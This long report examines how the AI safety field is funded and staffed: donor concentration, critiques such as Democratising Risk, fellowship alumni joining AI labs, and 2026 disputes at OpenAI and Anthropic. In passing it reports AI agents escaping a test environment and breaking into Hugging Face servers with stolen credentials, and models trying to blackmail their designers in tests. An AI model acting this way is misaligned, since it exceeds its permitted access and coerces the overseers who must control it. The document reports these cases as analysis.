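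Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, thinks the important question is whether anyone else could replace an organisation's main funder if it left. He believes nobody could do so for many of Coefficient Giving's grantees. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars (2026) recalls strategy meetings at which people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He acknowledges that he runs an advisory business and a fund that would benefit if donors spread their money around. But his account suggests how a funder can shape research without giving instructions.

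### "Democratising Risk"

Carla Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked at institutes that depended on such donors, made the charge in detail. Cremer was at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field and combines three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in enhanced or digital forms of life. Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible, so they count an extra happy person as a gain. Strong longtermists think the best choice is often the one with the best expected effects on the distant future. Someone who holds all three beliefs will see the loss of a vast, technologically advanced future as about the worst thing that could happen.

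Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers much more than extinction. It counts both a nuclear war that killed everyone and a billion years of sustainable, fair life on Earth without major technical progress as existential catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would put both in the same category. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the view that only results make an act right or wrong. Total utilitarians are only some of that group. Cremer and Kemp object to relying on an unpopular view when the subject concerns everyone and the researchers advise governments, though they do not claim that such a view must be false.

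Cremer and Kemp also think these values affect what the field recommends. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord ranks AI as the largest existential risk of the next century but recommends research on making advanced AI safe, rather than delaying or stopping it. People in the field are more willing to call for bans on dangerous biological experiments. Cremer and Kemp suspect that this is because a techno-utopian future needs advanced AI but not more dangerous viruses. This is a guess about motives. Stopping a few laboratories may simply be easier than stopping a commercial race, though they had not seen a convincing argument that it is.

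To show how dominant the approach was, they compared citations. Two of Bostrom's papers, from 2002 and 2013, had 1,046 between them, while one of the few papers to propose an alternative framework, from 2018, had 24. But Bostrom's papers had been out longer. Per paper per year, the gap shrinks from more than fortyfold to about fivefold, which is still large but may only reflect that Bostrom published first.

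Cremer and Kemp's most practical proposal is to separate the ethics from the science. A biologist can study whether an engineered virus could kill everyone without deciding how much future generations matter. For choices that depend on values, such as how much surveillance to accept for safety, they want public deliberation and a wider range of people involved.

When the paper came out, Cremer wrote that more than twenty people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical, and that it had reached its twenty-eighth version. She said that she and her co-author had lost friends, collaborators and mentors, and that some senior scholars had tried to stop publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Others had helped to improve the paper even though they disagreed with it. She did not know whether the fears about funding were justified, and she gave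 no example of a funder punishing a critic.

The public response was friendlier. William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, said he was sorry for what they had gone through and offered to fund detailed criticism of the movement's ideas or support it in other ways. Another reader disagreed with much of the paper but thought it well within normal academic dissent. A third found it inconceivable that Open Philanthropy would stop funding an institute with dozens of researchers because of one article.

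That reader may well have been right about Open Philanthropy. But people who fear losing a grant may keep quiet even if the funder would have welcomed their criticism. Nobody can count the papers that researchers decide not to write, so critics and defenders both struggle to prove whether the fear has done any damage. Cremer and Kemp's criticism had become part of the field's literature by 2024, when an academic publisher included their paper in *An Anthology of Global Risk*. That version still describes the field as dominated by the techno-utopian approach (Cremer and Kemp, 2024).

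### The culture of AI safety

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, came to the subject as an outsider, though she had met effective altruists for years as a graduate student at Berkeley. In 2022 she saw the FTX Future Fund start giving large sums to a still small, close-knit community, and she and four colleagues at Princeton began to study it. They published "Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of producing knowledge and deciding what to believe.

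In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of a philosophy podcast, she explains that they started with the people and projects the Future Fund supported. Many had backgrounds in computer science, mathematics, physics or philosophy and had read the same few books, including *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice*. A summary from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, lists the four activities that the study examined:

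- Web forums and career advice bring people in, and suggest what they should read and where they might work.
- Forecasting puts dates and probabilities on dangers that nobody has yet observed.
- Research papers turn the worries into technical problems. Authors often post them on the forums without peer review, and others quickly build on them.
- Prize competitions pay people to work on questions that the organisers have chosen.

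Ahmed and her colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another. A student might join a campus group, find the forums and keep reading them after taking a job at an AI company. Others take the same ideas into universities and think tanks.

This kind of study can show how ideas, people and money circulate, but not whether this changed anyone's mind. Finding that out would mean asking people what they believed before they joined, or comparing them with similar people who never joined. The study also started with a funder's grantees, who were bound to have something in common. Bioethics and climate science have careers advice, conferences and prizes too, so showing that AI safety is unusual would require comparing it with such fields.

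Some of Ahmed's observations suggest that money and belief do not always go together. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), an interview with her and the editors of the special issue in which the article appeared, she recalls people wearing effective altruism T-shirts and the like who told her that they liked the community but did not agree with all the ideas. She also mentions computer science professors who used Future Fund money to get out of teaching for a term and saw it as just another grant. She worries that they never looked into the donor's aims. But they may also have done the research they would have done anyway, like some winners of the 2015 safety grants.

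Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society edited the special issue, collecting papers about power in AI that had struggled to find a publisher. Metcalf says earlier reviewers had often found them too negative about the AI research community. The contributors then reviewed one another's papers. This got the work published, but sympathetic reviewers are less likely to question an assumption they share, and critics make the same objection to the AI safety forums.

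### Did extinction crowd out other harms?

Before ChatGPT, researchers had spent years documenting harm that AI was already doing, such as hiring software that favoured men and face recognition that led police to arrest the wrong person. Many of them feel that politicians and funders turned to hypothetical disasters instead. Metcalf says that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, and asks, "How much oxygen is that taking up?"

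The best evidence on public attention contradicts the complaint that warnings of catastrophe distract from immediate harms. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three survey experiments with 10,800 people, in which some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. The headlines made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. But this finding may not apply to a Senate office, where staff who spend time on one bill have less time for others.

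It is also unclear whether bias researchers lost donations. Coefficient Giving supports about a dozen causes, including AI safety. If it had given less to AI safety, the money would more likely have gone to global health or another catastrophic risk than to research on discrimination. By contrast, any public money the National Science Foundation put into its $20 million safety programme, which Ahmed cites, could have paid for other computer science.

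The obvious test of the safety money's effect would be to count academic posts or grants for work on present-day harms before and after it arrived, but nobody appears to have done this. Ahmed also thinks technology companies moved people onto large language models when they could have been doing something else. They surely did, but the commercial success of ChatGPT explains this better than philanthropy does.

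In the clearest case of exclusion, the British government ruled out work on bias at its AI Security Institute. Researchers could no longer expect to study discrimination in AI systems there, however good their work was.

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that such boundaries matter because they influence what researchers read, whom they work with and whom politicians treat as experts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count work on bias and privacy as AI safety, so they want the people who do it to work more closely with those who study catastrophic risks, and both groups to be included in political discussions of AI safety. Some of the technical work already overlaps, since methods for seeing how a model reaches its answers could reveal discrimination as well as deception.

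They also want people to judge each project on its merits, but a donor could do that, accept their definition, and still conclude that preventing extinction matters most. A broader definition would probably change who gets invited to a conference or a parliamentary hearing more than it would change Coefficient Giving's budget.

In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) argue that AI's funders and developers work through networks of power and wealth, which they try to preserve. If so, the rivalry between two groups of researchers matters less than the power of the companies both groups study.

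### The case for a committed funder

Defenders reply that someone always steers research. Expert panels told NIAID which pathogens to prioritize, and MacArthur's staff preferred stability to disarmament. Ahmed partly agrees. When people ask her whether the AI safety community has distorted think tanks, philanthropy and polling, she answers that it uses them as they were designed to be used, and she blames the institutions for being so easy to sway.

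An AI safety group turned down by Coefficient Giving still has fewer options than a scientist turned down by one NIH institute. The scientist may be able to apply to another institute, and Congress can question the agency's director in public.

A stronger reply is that new subjects need a patient funder who does not wait for general agreement. A representative panel of citizens or professors would probably not have paid for AI safety research in 2015, when few computer scientists took it seriously. One defender of the field made a similar argument in reply to Cremer and Kemp, saying that people who care most about the distant future are over-represented in existential-risk research but almost absent from most other fields, so different ethical communities are specialising. This seems right for research but works less well for policy, because a law on AI or surveillance also binds people who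 do not share the specialists' values.

People in the field also disagree with each other more than the charge implies. Cremer worked at the institute that Bostrom founded, and Thorstad attacked a main argument for reducing existential risk while Open Philanthropy was funding his institute. Cremer and Kemp complained that the field preferred safety research to slowing AI down, but Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, now lists speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI among his priorities.

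The field's work has also shifted from foundations and strategy towards technical research. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 attempt to trace the field's research directions, classifies 67% of the events it records from 2005 to 2013 as foundations and strategy, but only 6% of those from 2024 to 2026. Technical work had reached about 60%, and an engineer does not need to be a total utilitarian to test whether a model lies. These shares depend on what counts as an event, but a shift this large suggests that the field does not simply repeat its founders' philosophy.

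Defenders add that the worries about AI predate the donors, and that recent events have made them more credible. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people, as Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts. Governments now take the possibility seriously. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a critical review of the arguments, notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated to the European Parliament a warning about the risk of extinction from AI. In October 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shares that concern, became chair of one of the groups drafting the Commission's code of practice for AI.

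Political attention alone cannot settle the argument, because critics say that the donors bought that attention. The behaviour of AI models is better evidence. OpenAI, which has no commercial reason to exaggerate such a danger, put GPT-5 in its own "High" risk category for biological and chemical misuse. In artificial tests, other models have tried to blackmail their designers. But the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has also influenced what people measure, because it paid for tests of hacking and biological abilities that developers and governments now use. Nobody has put the same money into tests for the harms its staff consider less important, though this does not make the existing results wrong.

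### Regrantors, outside reviewers and second funders

The simplest remedy is to let more people decide on grants. In regranting, a donor gives someone else a budget and lets them choose the projects. Manifund works partly this way and moved about $7 million to some 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026, often within days. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives around 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for quick grants. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving handed its grants for career changes to BlueDot, along with money to support them. These arrangements spread the decisions among more people but don't necessarily add a new source of money.

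The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. Most of its remaining money was due to go through Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which fifteen part-time evaluators advise several donors. The first round was expected to distribute about $45 million, but by November the scheme had not published a list of winners. The evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky and other well-known figures from the same community, so the scheme increases the number of judges more than the range of views.

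The Survival and Flourishing Fund went furthest in 2026, when it brought in Moskovitz as a second funder beside Tallinn and divided its main round into three tracks, each with its own recommenders. The fund had expected to recommend $2 million to $4 million in its Freedom Track, but that track ended up with $31 million, about half of the round. Dividing the decision among panels can evidently produce results the organisers did not foresee. But the head of the company that runs the process admitted that it had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that some projects they recommended had not received money.

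The fund also asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. It had at first wrongly said that they could approve or veto grants, but later clarified that their advice was not binding. Three of the four organisations it named already work on AI safety, so most of the known reviewers came from within the field. In October it withdrew one recommended grant because it found the recipient's public statements objectionable. Whatever those statements were, such power makes other applicants careful about what they write.

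Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million in that round. He became the fund's second donor, but the field already depended on him more than on any other. A grantee's list of funders can also look more diverse than it is. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology among the group's backers. That list is much more diverse than most, although the Georgetown center itself began with $55 million from Open Philanthropy.

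Coefficient Giving encourages this mixture of funders. Many of its best grantees want only a minority of their money from any one source, so a dollar from someone else can allow them to accept another dollar from Coefficient Giving. It has also sometimes offered formal matching grants. The Astralis Foundation may be the best example of a separate source. It pools money from more than a dozen donors, says none dominates, and takes nothing from the major AI companies or their employees. It planned to distribute or commit around $100 million in 2026, a tenth of Coefficient Giving's expected total.

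Lewars also takes seriously a danger of having more funders, called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one. If five funders judge independently, the chance that at least one funds the project is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). But having more funders also makes good projects more likely to be funded. If each funder has a 40% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, the chance that all five reject it is only 1% (0.4⁵).

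Lewars concludes that the field needs a handful of large, professional funders who compare notes. Comparing notes would help them stop harmful projects, but it would also make their judgements less independent, so they would be more likely to overlook the same good projects. Hiring from the same small circle would have a similar effect. Lewars suggests recruiting more widely, for example from the roughly 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs.

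New donors may not solve this by themselves. Coefficient Giving's AI teams report in a recruitment appeal, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, and that most of that money is waiting on "a tiny number" of advisers who can find and check projects. Coefficient Giving is hiring more advisers and already advises more than 20 other donors on AI safety. If the new donors follow its advice, its share of the money could keep falling while its staff choose as many of the projects as before.

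## AI companies hire the people the field trained, 2021 to 2026

As a first-year student at Harvard, Gabriel Wu received a copy of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk. He joined a small group that discussed the subject weekly in a dining hall, attended a workshop and a research bootcamp, and later ran the university's AI safety team. He now works on alignment at OpenAI. Asya Bergal uses his story to argue for capacity building, as an example of how such programmes change careers.

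Some people in the field would not call this hiring a success, because graduates may work on "capabilities", which means making AI systems more powerful rather than safer. Even if all of a programme's graduates joined AI companies and stayed for decades, they could leave the world in more danger by advancing capabilities more than safety. American biodefence had a similar problem, since research on protecting people from anthrax put anthrax in more laboratories.

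### Where the alumni work

Nobody appears to have published a reliable breakdown of fellowship alumni by employer. MATS said in 2025 that more than 200 of its roughly 450 alumni were working on safety at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood Research and similar places. That count combines the companies with a government body and several non-profits.

The figures in an analysis of MATS's 2025 alumni survey are hard to use, although they look more precise. In its table, about 95% of the 106 respondents are at an AI safety organisation and about 81% are at a "frontier lab", a company that builds the most advanced AI. Most people have one job, so the two categories must overlap heavily. The accompanying text gives a lower figure, with 50 to 80% or more of each intake at a safety non-profit or business. The respondents were also the more engaged and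 successful alumni.

The evidence on how many alumni do capabilities work is slightly better. In MATS's 2024 survey, three people who had finished the full programme said they did. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and the third was helping safety start-ups at an incubator. More recently, someone at MATS said that eight alumni work in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job. If 75% of alumni work on safety, as MATS reports, then roughly 9% work on capabilities. But this estimate relies on job titles, and a safety researcher at an AI company may spend much of the week making a product more reliable.

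The companies are attractive because they pay far more than universities pay doctoral students or the British government pays its researchers, and because they can afford to train new frontier models. A MATS fellow's computing budget covers many experiments on existing models, but only company staff routinely work with models before release.

The field's most popular research strategy also draws people towards the companies. Ryan Kidd of MATS says in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that most of the field's money and people now go into what Jan Leike called an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). This is an AI system that speeds up alignment research more than it speeds up capabilities research. Building or testing one requires the best models available. Some researchers think the plan can't work, because an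 AI strong enough to help would already be dangerous. Kidd answers that AI coding tools have been useful without being dangerous, though he grants that critics would say alignment takes better research judgement than coding does.

Philanthropy pays for much of this training, while company employees serve as mentors and help choose the fellows. In February 2026 an organiser surveyed 59 people attending a meeting of leaders in existential-risk work. One respondent wrote that most AI safety fellowships "act as internship programmes for the labs", which they thought was fine but not enough. Technical safety research ranked tenth of fourteen areas, well behind advocacy and policy, with 15% of respondents picking it as one of those that most needed significantly more resources.

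### The case that field-building has done harm

Organisers have known about this objection for years. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd (2023) lists the concern that such programmes drive AI progress "by encouraging talent that ends up furthering capabilities", and calls it real and important.

One reader of Bergal's article went much further, arguing that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all, loosely speaking, came out of efforts to build the existential-risk field. If those companies count, the reader argued, capacity building "has probably been strongly net negative to date", but the reader was not sure they should count.

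Anthropic has the closest connection to the existential-risk field. Its founders left OpenAI to start it in 2021, and according to Huamani (2026) it has long presented itself as more safety-minded than the other leading companies. Its early investors included Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, three of the largest donors to existential-risk work. DeepMind's connection is looser because Demis Hassabis had founded it before most of the field's funding arrived. Another critic, writing on the effective altruism movement's own forum, argues that OpenAI's fast growth "under a safety guise" and the creation of a supposedly safer competitor each brought advanced AI so much closer that nothing else the movement did could make up for it. The critic acknowledges that the article is one-sided.

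Safety research may also have made the products better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Leike and Paul Christiano helped to develop, was meant to get AI systems to do what people want, but it also made chatbots pleasant and useful enough to sell. A second reader of Bergal's article worried that methods like this help companies move faster by controlling today's systems, but will fail on systems much smarter than people. In that case the research would mostly backfire. The reader no longer believes the most extreme version of this argument, but knows people who do.

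Companies would surely have looked for a way to make their chatbots follow instructions even if nobody had worried about extinction. Safety researchers probably got the method developed sooner, but nobody can say how much sooner.

### Counting researchers on both sides

A reader defended MATS with a hypothetical example. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and a programme adds 500 to each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety workers falls from 10:1 to 7:1, even though half the graduates went into capabilities work.

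The calculation can also account for capabilities researchers bringing the danger closer. If advanced AI would otherwise arrive in ten years, and progress is proportional to the number of people working on it, the extra 500 capabilities researchers would bring it forward by about six months. In the remaining nine and a half years, 1,500 safety researchers would do about 14,300 person-years of work, compared with 10,000 without the programme, though governments would have six months less to pass laws.

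A headcount is misleading when the people are not average. Someone who founds an AI company, or invents a technique that makes chatbots commercially useful, may speed up AI development more than hundreds of ordinary engineers. Noam Brown, one of Open Philanthropy's first seven doctoral fellows, later helped build OpenAI's reasoning models. A headcount also leaves out reputation. Respected safety researchers at a company may reassure investors, politicians and other recruits, whatever their research achieves.

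The person at MATS who gave the 8 to 1 ratio thought one new safety researcher might offset about 100 new capabilities researchers, though they did not consider 10 unreasonable. MATS does enormous good by either estimate, but both are guesses by someone who works there.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of this discussion, replied that anyone who blames field-building for the AI companies must also credit it for the wider effort to deal with AI's dangers. He argued that governments and others now have ideas to draw on because people worried early and in public. Habryka still found it "pretty plausible" that field-building's total effect had been bad. He considers a programme good if it leads people to jobs that reward helping others understand what is going on, and bad if those jobs reward building more powerful AI or gaining personal power.

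Bergal agrees with the point about credit. She thinks that without the movement the world would face much the same dangers with less preparation. She also expects any acceleration to be much smaller from now on, because so much money and talent is going into AI for other reasons.

She is probably right about the future, because an extra engineer makes little difference to a company with thousands of them. The charge of harm is much more plausible for the years when a few dozen people were founding companies and inventing methods. But her point also weakens the case for sending safety researchers into companies. A recruit makes AI very little safer by taking a safety job if the company could easily have hired someone equally good.

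### What safety staff have changed

People who defend working inside an AI company usually argue that safety staff affect what it builds and what it tells the public. The events of 2026 provide some evidence.

In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was METR's technical contact. In September Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's.

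Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports on a letter in which twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote that OpenAI also paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. She adds that OpenAI had new monitoring systems by late October and that, when the company replayed the incident, the systems raised the alarm more than 30 hours before the breach.

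The letter also contains evidence against the defence. According to the letter, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The company made its big changes only after the breach.

Safety staff have also tried to keep AI systems easy to monitor. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other AI systems can check this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. Korbak investigated why this reasoning had become less revealing in OpenAI's Astra models. Korbak's colleague Mikita Balesni was trying to get several companies to promise not to build models whose reasoning nobody could monitor. An outsider could have written a paper about the danger, but would have had little chance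 of examining the models or negotiating between the companies.

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. The list saved on 28 July in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026) has 1,134 named or anonymous entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was among those who signed. A politician would find it harder to dismiss this request from the people building the technology than from a non-profit. Almost a quarter signed anonymously, which suggests that many did not feel safe signing under their own names.

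Anthropic's record is mixed too. It held back its Mythos model in April because of the security flaws the model could find, but in February it had loosened its responsible scaling policy. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the industry, had understood that policy as a promise to stop building AI systems if the company could no longer control them. Her colleague Heidy Khlaaf told reporters that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety", according to the institute. Khlaaf had always had a low opinion of the policy because it dealt more with future catastrophes than with the harm chatbots do now.

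One Anthropic employee had published a partial list of things that would make them quit, including a severe or wilful violation of this policy. That gives the company a reason to follow the policy, but if it rewrites the policy first, there may be no violation to resign over.

Some people do resign. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, left publicly in September 2026, warning that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted. A public resignation can draw attention to a danger, but the company also loses one of the people most likely to object next time.

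### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

In early October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had previously worked at organisations that field-builders helped to create or staff. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, whose chief executive had trained at MATS. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. Korbak had written a doctoral thesis on aligning language models and worked at Anthropic.

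OpenAI said that the people it dismissed had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear company policies. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with a number of violations, but did not specify them. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

The researchers gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

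In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to the company's safety oversight groups, Korbak, Wang and Balesni defended their conduct. They wrote that Wang had been given access to an executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT had not done so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive email, they said, she told the executive within minutes. They also said that Balesni had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and that Korbak had tried to follow rules the company was still writing during the investigation. The three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's models to The Information, a technology news site.

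Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the personal phones of the three and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. This is an ordinary privacy setting, though it could also be a sign that they had something to hide. The members of Congress asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the three had shared and with whom, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

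Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings prove companies can't be trusted to do so. Koch helps AI whistleblowers for a living and was likely to take their side. But part of the argument holds even if OpenAI is telling the truth. The company set the rules, investigated the breach and decided the punishment, and it has published none of the evidence. Outsiders and most remaining employees therefore can't tell whether the firings were fair or retaliatory.

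The three people who lost their jobs are able researchers and will find others. Their former colleagues may now be more careful about whom they talk to, which matters more for the field because the defence of working inside companies depends on those conversations. Oxford's philosophers could stop FHI from hiring, but they had no control over whom its researchers talked to.

### A statement against Anthropic

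The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that does research and field-building, helped launch *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

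This complaint is partly about recruitment, because it refers to "employees". A graduate of an AI safety fellowship who would never work for an ordinary technology company may join one with a reputation for caution. If that reputation is undeserved, field-builders have helped supply staff to companies in a race they wanted to prevent.

Some signatories came from the field. Max Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute, which ran the 2015 grant competition, and Thomas Dietterich, an established computer scientist, won one of its grants. Geoffrey Irving had been chief scientist at the British institute that tests Anthropic's models. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. All four have spent years on the problem and clearly take the danger seriously.

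Others had different reasons to sign. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, picks out Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, who campaigns for faster AI development. A co-founder of xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, also signed. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) rightly calls the group a rare coalition, but such a broad group can agree that Anthropic is hypocritical without agreeing on what it should do instead. The more than 1,000 signatures are evidence that the company's reputation for safety is in dispute, but not that it is less safe than its rivals, which the statement doesn't claim. The statement singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as an AI safety company while doing what the others do.

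### Safety money from AI wealth

Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its share sale, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). Fortune had reported in October that each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. At that valuation, a founder who owned 1% of the company would be promising $12 billion, about 21 times what the main philanthropic funders gave to AI safety in 2025. However, a pledge to give money away does not commit the founders to spending it on AI safety, and the shares could lose much of their value before anyone sells them.

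The founders can give away their shares and still run the company because, Fortune reported, they jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. An AI safety group that took their money would be studying a company its donors control. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar conflict because its wealth is mostly a stake in OpenAI. Outsiders cannot check whether it funds OpenAI's critics until it publishes a list of its safety grants.

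Some conflicts of interest are on record. For example, OpenAI contributed to the British institute's grants while the institute was testing OpenAI's models. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Matt Clifford, the chair of Britain's research agency ARIA, said he would step down after critics pointed to possible conflicts with his new full-time job at Anthropic. It also cites a Financial Times report that the British institute did not get to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release. Nothing suggests that this is connected to Clifford's move, but it shows that the institute has little power to insist on testing a model before release.

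The most serious fear is that donors from AI companies will stop funding people who criticise those companies. No public case of this seems to exist, but most of the money has not arrived yet and, as with Coefficient Giving's grantees, nobody can count the criticisms that people decide not to publish.

Even employees who plan to give their shares to charity have a reason to keep quiet about a danger, because they can give more if the share price rises. The Anthropic employee who listed reasons to quit had thought about this, and promised not to count their pay or their pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet, though nobody else can enforce that promise.

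A research group can protect itself by refusing the money, as the Astralis Foundation already does. So far, refusing has meant giving up a fairly small part of the field's funding, but it could mean giving up most of it if even one founder's pledge goes mainly to AI safety.
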